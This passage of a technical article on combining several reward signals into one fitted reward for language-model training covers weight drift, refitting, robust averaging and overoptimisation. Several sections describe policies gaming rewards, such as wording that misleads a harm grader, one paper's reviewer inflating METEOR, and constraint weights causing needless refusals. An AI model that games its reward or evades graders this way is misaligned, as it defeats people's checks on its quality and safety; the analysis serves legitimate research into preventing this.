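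The signals also changed between fitting the weights and producing the final ranking. The judges scored one ability per query for the fitting, but the benchmark has them score several related abilities together, which saves about 60% of the queries. Liang and colleagues found that this grouping reproduces the original scores better than scoring all abilities at once, but they don't report whether the totals agree with people as well as before.

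They also tried each of the three judges alone. With task weights, agreement ranged from 80.58% to 83.06%, compared with 88.96% for all three together. They fitted new weights for each judge, so the experiment shows how much agreement drops with fewer judges, not what happens if a developer changes the judge and keeps the old weights.

### From one year to another

All of these comparisons come from one collection, so they can't show how well weights work over time. Tan and colleagues came closer to testing this. They fitted models on 1,417 papers submitted in 2019 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and predicted the average reviewer scores of 1,991 papers from 2021. Ridge regression was one of their two main methods. They left out 2020 because reviewers used a different rating scale that year.

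Tan and colleagues report that the prediction error changed only modestly between the years. They don't publish the fitted weights for each year, but the method's choice of aspects is indirect evidence of how the weights varied. When it could pick only two aspects, it nearly always chose the rigour of the evidence and usually added originality. For two of the three language models, it more often added significance instead when fitted on 2019 alone. This made the average error at most 0.013 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 10, than always choosing rigour and originality. The apparent importance of similar aspects can therefore shift without much effect on predictions.

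This is weak evidence about a combined reward. The regression predicted review scores from human assessments of each aspect, which a language model had extracted from the same reviews, so the predictions look better than they would with independent assessments. The study also predicts ratings of papers and doesn't compare responses to the same prompt.

### Distorted judges

Sprejer and colleagues tested what happens when judges become harsher, more generous or less willing to use extreme scores, which EcomWriteBench didn't test. They had ten language-model judges score 2,000 responses, each for a different quality such as truthfulness or conciseness. The ratings to predict also came from a language model, which gave each rating as one persona chosen at random from a set of 14, including a child, a professor and a chief executive.

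| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges, fixed scale | 0.498 |
| Linear baselines | 0.544 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

Sprejer and colleagues say their linear baselines apply linear regression to the mean of the ten judges or to the best single judge, rather than to the ten judges' separate scores. Regression on the mean estimates only a slope and a constant, which can raise R² but can't change the order of any two responses unless the slope is negative. The comparison doesn't seem to include a sum with ten separate weights, so it's unclear how much the additive model's curves contribute.

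When Sprejer and colleagues distorted the judges' scores, the R² of the plain mean fell by up to 40%, while that of the learned models stayed fairly stable. They don't state whether they refitted the models after each distortion, but they almost certainly did. One of the distortions shifts scores up by a constant. If all ten judges scored 0.5 higher and the weights of a linear formula fitted before the shift added up to 2, the formula would rate every response one point too high, and its R² would drop. Refitting would fix this fully by lowering the formula's constant term. Sprejer and colleagues also explain the stability by saying that the models learn each judge's calibration "during training", which can correct a distortion only if the training data contain it.

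The test therefore supports refitting the weights after a judge changes, not keeping the old ones. In an earlier post about the project, Faustino and Avalos write that any change to the set of judges requires retraining the model that combines them.

R² also makes the plain mean look worse than it would in a ranking task, where adding a constant to a judge's scores doesn't change the order.

Sprejer and colleagues then corrupted the ratings used for training. With random noise in 30% of them, R² stayed above 0.50. When half the ratings came from personas that were consistently too harsh or generous, or that avoided extreme scores, R² fell below 0.40. Here too, some of the drop in R² comes from changes in the scale of the ratings rather than their order, since a persona that squeezes its ratings from 0–10 into 2–8 still ranks the responses the same way.

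The student persona's ratings were easier to predict (R² of 0.693) than the child's (0.442), but these figures come from separate fits. The paper doesn't test the student's fitted model on the child's ratings, which would have shown how well it works when what people value changes.

The harmlessness judge was among the least important in the additive model. The personas may have cared little about harm, but it could also be that few of the responses were harmful. A developer who dropped the judge because of its low importance could miss harmful responses when the prompts change.

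### Adjusting the weights to a new mix

If only the mix of prompts has changed, the developer can refit the weights on the old comparisons, weighting each one by its type's new share of prompts divided by its old share. In the tutorial example, quick questions fell from 80% of prompts to 30%, so each of their comparisons counts 0.375 times. Tutorials rose from 20% to 70%, so each of theirs counts 3.5 times. The refitted length weight is 0.62, which is right for the new mix.

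Reweighting takes no new human judgments, but it makes the fit less precise. If the gold set had 500 comparisons, the 100 tutorial comparisons would now get most of the weight, and the fit would be only about as precise as one from 195 comparisons drawn from the new mix. Reweighting also can't correct for prompt types missing from the gold set or for changes in what people want.

### Adding a few new labels

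The developer needs new human comparisons if the old set lacks the relevant prompts or if preferences have changed. A small new batch is too noisy to fit on its own, and pooling it with a large old set may barely change the weights. A compromise is to fit the new batch while shrinking the weights towards their old values.

In the example of the follow-up question, the developer could count each of the 400 old comparisons as a fortieth of a new one, so that together they have the influence of ten new ones. The weight would then be 0.04 instead of 0.96, which is much closer to the −0.20 from the new labels alone but less dependent on 40 people's choices.

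Forty comparisons are too few to choose the penalty reliably by cross-validation, so how much to trust the old weights is partly a matter of judgment. As a rough guide, the best μ for the shop texts was between 1 and 3 with 11 to 52 comparisons per task, so the weights from the level above counted for about as much as one to three comparisons. A developer who knows that the policy has changed should pull the affected weights less strongly toward their old values, and can keep a strong pull on the rest.

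The new comparisons should include responses from current models. Faustino and Avalos point out that a dataset can become outdated as language models improve. If most old comparisons pair a correct answer with a wrong one, they provide little evidence about how to choose between two correct answers.

### Refitting after a signal is replaced

When a grader changes, the human comparisons are still valid, so the best option is usually to rescore the stored responses with the new grader and refit the weights. For 500 comparisons, this takes at most 1,000 queries, and it requires only that someone kept the responses as well as the verdicts.

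Without the stored responses, the developer can at least put the new signal on the old scale by having the old and new versions score the same few hundred unlabelled responses, several per prompt. If the gaps between responses to the same prompt are typically twice as large with the new version, the developer should halve its scores. Comparing these gaps is better than comparing all the scores, because a reward model may give high scores to every answer to an easy prompt, and such differences between prompts don't affect how responses to the same prompt are ranked.

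Halving doesn't help if the new version bunches its scores at the top, but the developer can match ranks instead. If 30% of responses scored below 0.5 with the old grader and 30% score below 0.8 with the new one, a new score of 0.8 is converted to 0.5.

Neither correction accounts for a change in accuracy. Suppose the old grader's leads had a correlation of 0.6 with people's preferences, the new grader's have one of 0.3, and both are uncorrelated with the other signals. After standardising, the best weight for the new grader is half the old one. A more accurate grader should get a larger weight. Finding the size of the adjustment requires human judgments.

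A signal can also break even if nobody replaces it, for example when a grader starts refusing to answer. *RoPoLL*, a paper on panels of language-model judges, shows that a single corrupted judge can bias a plain average without limit. It proposes a robust average that tolerates corruption in up to half the panel.

Suppose three graders check for disallowed content in the refusal example and normally give the same scores. If one breaks and always returns 0, averaging the three raises the harmful answer's total from −0.90 to 0.05, close to the ideal refusal's 0.11. Taking the median keeps it at −0.90. But the median works only for graders that measure the same property. A median of separate scores for safety, accuracy and style could stay high despite a serious safety failure because the other two scores are fine.

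### Monitoring

The easiest check is to rescore a fixed set of responses every week. If the scores move, the signal has changed, perhaps because a provider updated the model behind a grader. Tracking the share of each prompt type, along with the average and spread of each signal, can reveal a change in the mix of prompts. These checks don't need human labels, but they wouldn't catch a change in what people want.

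To check whether the weights still work, people have to keep judging new comparisons. With 100 random comparisons a month, a drop of 10 points in agreement would stand out, but a drop of 3 wouldn't, even after three months of data.

A fall in agreement doesn't prove that the weights are out of date. When Liang and colleagues added disputed comparisons to their test, agreement with equal weights fell by about 10 points because the comparisons were harder. Equal weights aren't fitted to data, so they couldn't have gone out of date. Before replacing the weights, a developer should refit them and test the old and new versions on the same held-out comparisons. If the refit is no better, the signals may not measure something that now matters to people, or the new comparisons may be harder to judge.

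## What happens when a model is trained against the fitted reward?

A policy can get worse while its combined reward keeps rising, because training soon leads it to write responses unlike any in the gold set. Researchers call this overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the reward rises throughout training but the responses, by people's standards, improve only at first and then often decline.

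Agreement on a gold set measures how well the weights rank existing responses. During training, the same weights determine how much a change in one score counts relative to a change in another. In the refusal example, disallowed content has a weight of −3, so lowering the grader's probability of disallowed content by 0.1 raises the total reward by 0.3. Raising the reward model's score by 0.3 has the same effect, so training favours whichever change is easier to make.

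Most training methods also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the response's probability under the original model. If β is 0.1, a lead of 1.4 points makes a response as likely as one that was originally a million times more common. A gold set of a few hundred comparisons almost certainly contains no response that rare, so nobody has checked whether the weights score it sensibly.

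### When a penalty stops being large enough

Suppose the policy learns on harmless prompts to write the long, detailed answers that the reward model scores highly, and then answers harmful requests in the same style. The graders' scores stay the same, and the ideal refusal stays at 0.09 because a brief refusal has little room for extra detail.

| Reward model's score for the harmful answer | Total for the harmful answer | Total for the ideal refusal |
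|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2.5 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
| 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 4.0 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The weights rank the original responses perfectly but fail once the reward model's score reaches about 3. That score has no upper limit, but the penalty for disallowed content can't exceed 3 points because a probability can't exceed 1. The weights that brought OpenAI's hinge loss to zero, −1.42 and −4.10, would work until the score reached about 4, so a larger margin on the gold set delays the problem.

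With a much larger weight, such as −30, a harmful answer gains 15 points if its wording lowers the grader's probability of harm from 0.95 to 0.45, so training strongly rewards any wording that misleads the grader. Harmless answers that the grader wrongly scores as likely to be harmful also lose more points, which may be why OpenAI's larger hand-set weights led to more needless refusals.

### The best-of-n test of compositional preference models

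In 2023, Go and colleagues tested how reliable a fitted sum remains under strong selection for high scores. They used best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Raising n strengthens the selection without training a policy.

Collecting human judgments for every n would be expensive, so Go and colleagues used an existing reward model instead. They labeled comparisons with it, then used those labels both to fit their weighted sum of 14 signals and to train an ordinary reward model. A small language model generated 256 responses to each of 100 held-out prompts. For each n, they compared the average reward of the selected responses with the average score the existing reward model gave them.

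The table shows the rank correlation between these two averages as n grows. A value of 1 means the stand-in's score rose every time the reward did. HH-RLHF contains conversations with an assistant, and SHP contains questions and replies from online forums.

| Reward | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted sum, GPT-3.5 as grader | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Fitted sum, Flan-T5 as grader | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.665 | 0.057 |

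The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because both rewards use the same 3-billion-parameter language model. The GPT-3.5 version went only up to n = 16, where overoptimisation is less of a risk. The gap between the reward and the stand-in's score widened for every method, but less for the fitted sums.

Go and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of weights. They fitted each type of reward twice, on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, and used one fit to select responses and the other to check them. The two fitted sums gave similar scores even at n = 256, while the scores from the two ordinary reward models diverged. With smaller sets, the fitted sums became consistent at a little over 500 comparisons. Consistent fits can still share mistakes because both use the same grader, so a response that misleads the grader gets too high a score from both.

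Go and colleagues had Claude 2 judge whether the highest-scoring of 16 responses was better than one chosen at random. On HH-RLHF, the response chosen by the Flan-T5 sum won 74.2% of the time, against 58.8% for the ordinary reward model. On SHP the figures were 58.0% and 56.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The weights probably contributed little to the HH-RLHF result, because the response chosen by Flan-T5's helpfulness score alone won 70.7% of the time.

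Best-of-n is also a milder test than reinforcement learning, because it can make a response at most n times as likely as before, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. At n = 256, a one-in-a-million response is still selected less than once in 3,900 attempts.

Training against the fitted reward can also make odd weights harmful. The Flan-T5 sum has a weight of −0.12 on readability and −0.06 on relevance, probably because these signals overlap with others. These negative weights hardly matter for ranking existing responses if the overlapping signals rise and fall together. But a policy could learn to make its answers harder to read while keeping its other scores the same, which would increase its reward. Go and colleagues didn't train a policy, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

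### REMOR: fitted and uniform weights in training

*REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) trained two policies to write peer reviews of research papers, one with fitted reward weights and the other with uniform weights. Eight of the nine reward signals measure the share of a review's sentences that contain criticism, examples, suggestions and so on. The ninth, METEOR, measures how closely the review's wording matches the paper's.

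The human data were 130 votes on which of two reviews was better overall, with ties allowed. Taechoyotin and Acuna tried six ways of fitting the weights, adjusted the weights so that none was negative, and chose one method by five-fold cross-validation. The chosen method had an F1 score of 0.57 for predicting the votes. Out of a total weight of 9, METEOR got 8.67, suggestions 0.16, importance and relevance 0.11, and the other six signals 0.01 each.

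Some of this imbalance comes from units, because METEOR scores are tiny (human reviews average 0.026). But the units also affect training, where raising METEOR by 0.01 increases the reward as much as raising the share of sentences with suggestions by 54 percentage points.

The table shows the results on papers submitted to ICLR.

| Reviewer | Uniform reward | Fitted reward | METEOR | Share of sentences with criticism |
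|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.654 | 0.285 | 0.026 | 21.2% |
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 2.349 | 0.276 | 0.022 | 23.1% |
| Policy trained on uniform weights | 3.884 | 0.470 | 0.034 | 31.0% |
| Policy trained on fitted weights | 2.614 | 0.670 | 0.063 | 16.9% |

Each policy outscored the other on the reward it was trained on. On the fitted reward, the uniform-weight policy gained about half as much as the fitted-weight policy, but on the uniform reward, the fitted-weight policy gained only 17% as much as the uniform-weight policy. Training on the fitted weights nearly tripled the METEOR score, and criticism, which added almost nothing to the fitted reward, became less common. On papers from two other conferences, the uniform-weight policy scored 3.292 on the uniform reward and 0.731 on the fitted reward, while the fitted-weight policy scored 2.667 and 1.438.

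Taechoyotin and Acuna read the reviews and preferred those from the uniform-weight policy. They found the other policy's reviews too long, redundant and hard to understand, and blamed the emphasis on METEOR. Covering more of the paper's text can raise a review's METEOR score. Their preference comes from their own reading, not a blinded comparison, which they say experts should carry out.

The result is a warning about this fit more than about fitting in general. Other fits to the same 130 votes gave METEOR weights between 2.34 and 7.42, and one gave criticism a weight of 1.50. The uniform weights weren't a neutral comparison either, because METEOR supplied less than 1% of the uniform-weight policy's own reward but about 80% of the fitted-weight policy's.

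Cross-validation couldn't have caught the problem, because it tested the weights on reviews that already existed. On the papers from the two other conferences, the fitted-weight policy reached a METEOR score of 0.152, more than twice that of any earlier review system in the comparison. People had probably voted on few or no reviews with METEOR scores that high. A developer could have spotted the drift without new labels by plotting METEOR during training.

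### AutoRule: one hand-set weight for all the rules

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, avoided fitting separate weights. They gave a language model 256 comparisons from UltraFeedback, had it explain each preference, extracted rules from its reasoning and merged the duplicates. During training, a smaller model checks each response against every rule. The reward is

R = R_RM + 10 × (share of rules satisfied) − 7.5

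minus the usual KL penalty. The constant of 7.5 doesn't affect which response to a prompt scores higher, so the only weight that matters is the 10. Wang and Xiong chose it to match the scale of the reward model. It also means that the rules can never contribute more than 10 points, so a reward model's score could still outgrow them.

The model trained against the fitted reward won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a correction for length. The best model trained with the reward model alone won 16.8%. On UltraFeedback prompts, the gain over the best alternative was only 1.1 points. Language models judged the responses in both tests.

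The gain on AlpacaEval depended on details other than the rules. In the full version, a response satisfies a rule only if it is also concise. With both this requirement and the factor of 10 removed, the win rate fell to 14.5%. Another reduced version scored 16.5%, but the text and the results table are inconsistent about whether it lacked the factor or the requirement. Neither reduced version beat the best alternative.

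Wang and Xiong also looked for overoptimisation by training for two passes over the data. On UltraFeedback prompts, the win rate of two models trained without the rules began to fall after step 52, while AutoRule's stayed high. A stronger KL penalty and a lower learning rate also prevented the decline in a third model trained without the rules. On AlpacaEval, AutoRule finished about 5 points ahead of all three, though each measurement used only 128 prompts and has a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

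This result gives some support to Go and colleagues' finding that simple sums resist overoptimisation, this time with reinforcement learning. It doesn't show whether fitted weights would do better or worse than a plain mean, because Wang and Xiong didn't try them.

### Limiting what one signal can earn

A transform can stop a single signal from growing without limit. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed replacing each reward model's score r with

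log σ(r − r_ref)

before adding, where r_ref is the score of a response that is already good enough. Far below the reference, the transformed score rises almost one for one with r. Above it, the curve flattens and never exceeds zero.

In the refusal example, using the ideal refusal's reward-model score of 0.2 as the reference gives that refusal a transformed score of −0.69, so no answer can gain more than 0.69 points over it from the reward model. With the graders' weights still at −1 and −3, the penalties put the harmful answer 2.79 points behind, so it stays at least 2.1 points behind overall, however high its reward-model score climbs. Ordinary prompts may need different weights after this change of scale, so a developer should refit the weights on the transformed scores.

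Wang and colleagues give an example of how a plain sum lets one property compensate for another. One response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A second beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same total, so training on the plain sum favours neither. With transformed scores and β = 1, training multiplies the probability of the first response relative to the second by 1.8. This is because the transformed total is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on both properties, which is 81% for the first and 45% for the second. This interpretation assumes that the judgments on the two properties are independent for any given response.

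The transform also reduces the incentive to make tiny improvements. Moving from a response that beats the reference 99% of the time to one that beats it 99.9% of the time changes the odds by a factor of 10 with raw scores and 1.01 with transformed ones. A reward model probably can't reliably distinguish such responses anyway.

In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed sum gave better results than the raw sum at every strength of KL penalty. The raw sum usually sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and its results got worse as the policy moved further from the original model. A separate evaluator model, not people, judged the responses. The transformation doesn't protect against a misleading score below the reference, where its curve is still steep.

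### Constraints with adjustable weights

A developer can also set a limit for a signal and let training find the weight. Safe RLHF, a method from 2024, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit τ. The weight on harm, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes as training proceeds:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − τ))

Here C is the current policy's average harm score and η is the step size. Suppose the limit on the average probability of disallowed content is 0.02, the policy's average is 0.12, and η is 5. The weight rises from 3 to 3.5 in one step and keeps rising until the average falls to the limit. If the average later drops to 0.01, the weight falls by 0.05 per step. In the worked example, the penalty would therefore grow as the reward model's score for harmful answers rose.

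*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to overoptimisation. It found that each signal in a combined reward is useful only up to some point, and that correlations between the signals shift these points considerably. Its method uses multipliers to keep each signal from passing its point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with one reward model. It found that the function used to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1 made them respond too slowly, so they stayed high for too long after the policy had met its constraints. It replaced that function with clipping at −1 and 1.

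Constraints still need human judgment, because the developer has to choose a limit and know what it means in practice. If a grader falsely reports disallowed content with full confidence in 2% of harmless responses, a limit of 0.02 leaves no room for real violations, and the constraint's weight may keep rising until the policy refuses harmless requests. A policy can also meet a limit on the average while nearly always misbehaving on a few prompts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes newer variants that replace the average with stricter conditions, such as a guarantee that holds with high probability.

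Researchers also disagree about whether to use adjustable multipliers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that their guarantees hold only on average over the policies produced during training, and that averaging the parameters of large models isn't feasible. It uses a fixed penalty that applies only while expected harm exceeds the limit, so someone has to choose the size of the penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers but changes how they update, to try to guarantee convergence for the final policy. It gives the other objectives fixed preference weights, so a developer could fit those to human judgments and let the constraint set the safety weight.

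### Weights that follow the pace of learning

Other recent methods change the weights because a policy learns some objectives faster than others. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) includes a version that uses gradients to estimate how much the policy improves overall from learning each objective, then shifts weight accordingly. The paper reports better trade-offs than with fixed weights.

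*SAW* (2026) uses a measure that takes less computation. Once the policy has mastered a signal, nearly all its responses get similar scores and the remaining differences are mostly noise. SAW therefore makes each weight proportional to the signal's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). Suppose formatting scores average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and correctness scores average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Formatting then gets about 10% of the weight and correctness about 90%.

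These weights reflect how much the policy has left to learn about each signal, not how much people care about it. If almost every response avoids disallowed content, a rule like SAW's could reduce the weight on that signal even though the reward still needs to discourage such content. A developer who has fitted weights to human judgments would also be replacing them with weights that nobody has compared with people's choices. It seems safer to keep a minimum weight on serious faults and check the reward against human comparisons as it changes.

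### When to pause and collect labels

Whichever method a developer uses, new human judgments are the only direct check on whether the policy is still improving. Developers have reason to collect them when a signal has moved outside its range in the gold set, as METEOR probably did in REMOR, or when the reward has risen a lot since people last compared the policy's responses.

*The Perfect Blend* points out that each reward model in a mixture may have its own flaws, so a single stopping point for all of them is impractical. Plotting each signal separately helps, because the total can increase steadily while one signal rises sharply and another falls.

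The new comparisons should pair a response from the current policy with one from an earlier version, without telling annotators which is which. Pairs from the current policy alone can miss a fault that all its responses now share. If every response ends with the same empty flattery, for example, the comparisons can't reveal that people dislike it. With 100 such old-versus-new comparisons, the standard error of the preference rate is 5 percentage points, so people need to prefer the newer response about 60% of the time before an improvement is clear.

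Some of the comparisons should be pairs in which the combined reward scores the current policy's response much higher than the older response. If people still often prefer the older response and refitting the weights doesn't help, the policy is probably exploiting a faulty grader or has developed a fault that no signal measures.

### Why a refit needs old failures

Refitting only on the current policy's responses can make the reward worse, because a good policy no longer makes the mistakes that the reward has to penalise. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how the lack of these mistakes can make a working checker look broken.

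In one experiment, a policy had to solve maths problems and put the answer in a box. Training raised the share of responses with a boxed answer from 42% to 98%, and the share that were also correct from 30% to 65%. The format checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. AUC is the probability that a checker scores a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance.

The format checker still worked about as well after training, telling boxed answers from unboxed ones 99.5% of the time. But by then about 96% of the failures were wrong answers in the right format, which a format checker can't distinguish from successes. If q is the share of failures that pass the format check, even a perfect format checker has an AUC of only 1 − q/2.

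A developer who reacts to the low figure by retraining the checker can make the checker worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on language models that design software for analysing heart signals. The checker's job is to spot designs that exceed limits on memory or processing time. They retrained perfect checkers on the trained policies' designs, labelled only by overall success. The checkers' AUC on the original policies' designs fell from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91. When the retrained checkers helped select designs, more violations got through.

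Even with the correct labels for the limits, AUC still fell to 0.77 in one of four settings, because the new designs contained too few violations to learn from. Adding an equal number of designs from the original policy kept AUC at 1.00 in all four. The checkers were small models, and the experiment didn't include further training of a policy against them.

Fitted weights have the same weakness. If the responses in each new comparison don't differ in disallowed content, a refit with a ridge penalty sets that feature's weight to zero, as in the earlier example of homework questions, and the reward doesn't penalize such content in the next round of training. Keeping old comparisons that contain disallowed content prevents this, as does shrinking the weights towards their previous values.

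### How refitting uses up a gold set

Choosing the best of several policy checkpoints inflates the winner's result, just as choosing the best version of a grader's instructions does. If a developer compares 20 equally good checkpoints with the original model on the same 100 prompts, the winner's result will be up to about 9 points too high on average. Refitting the weights and choosing again adds to the inflation.

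Old labels also become less relevant as the policy changes, so a developer who plans several rounds should plan to collect new ones in each. With 200 new comparisons per round, the developer could use 100 to refit the weights and 100 to test them. Once the developer has acted on the test results, those 100 comparisons are no longer a fair test, so they can join the fitting data for the next round. The developer should keep a separate set of prompts unused until training is over, then have people judge the final policy's responses to them only once.
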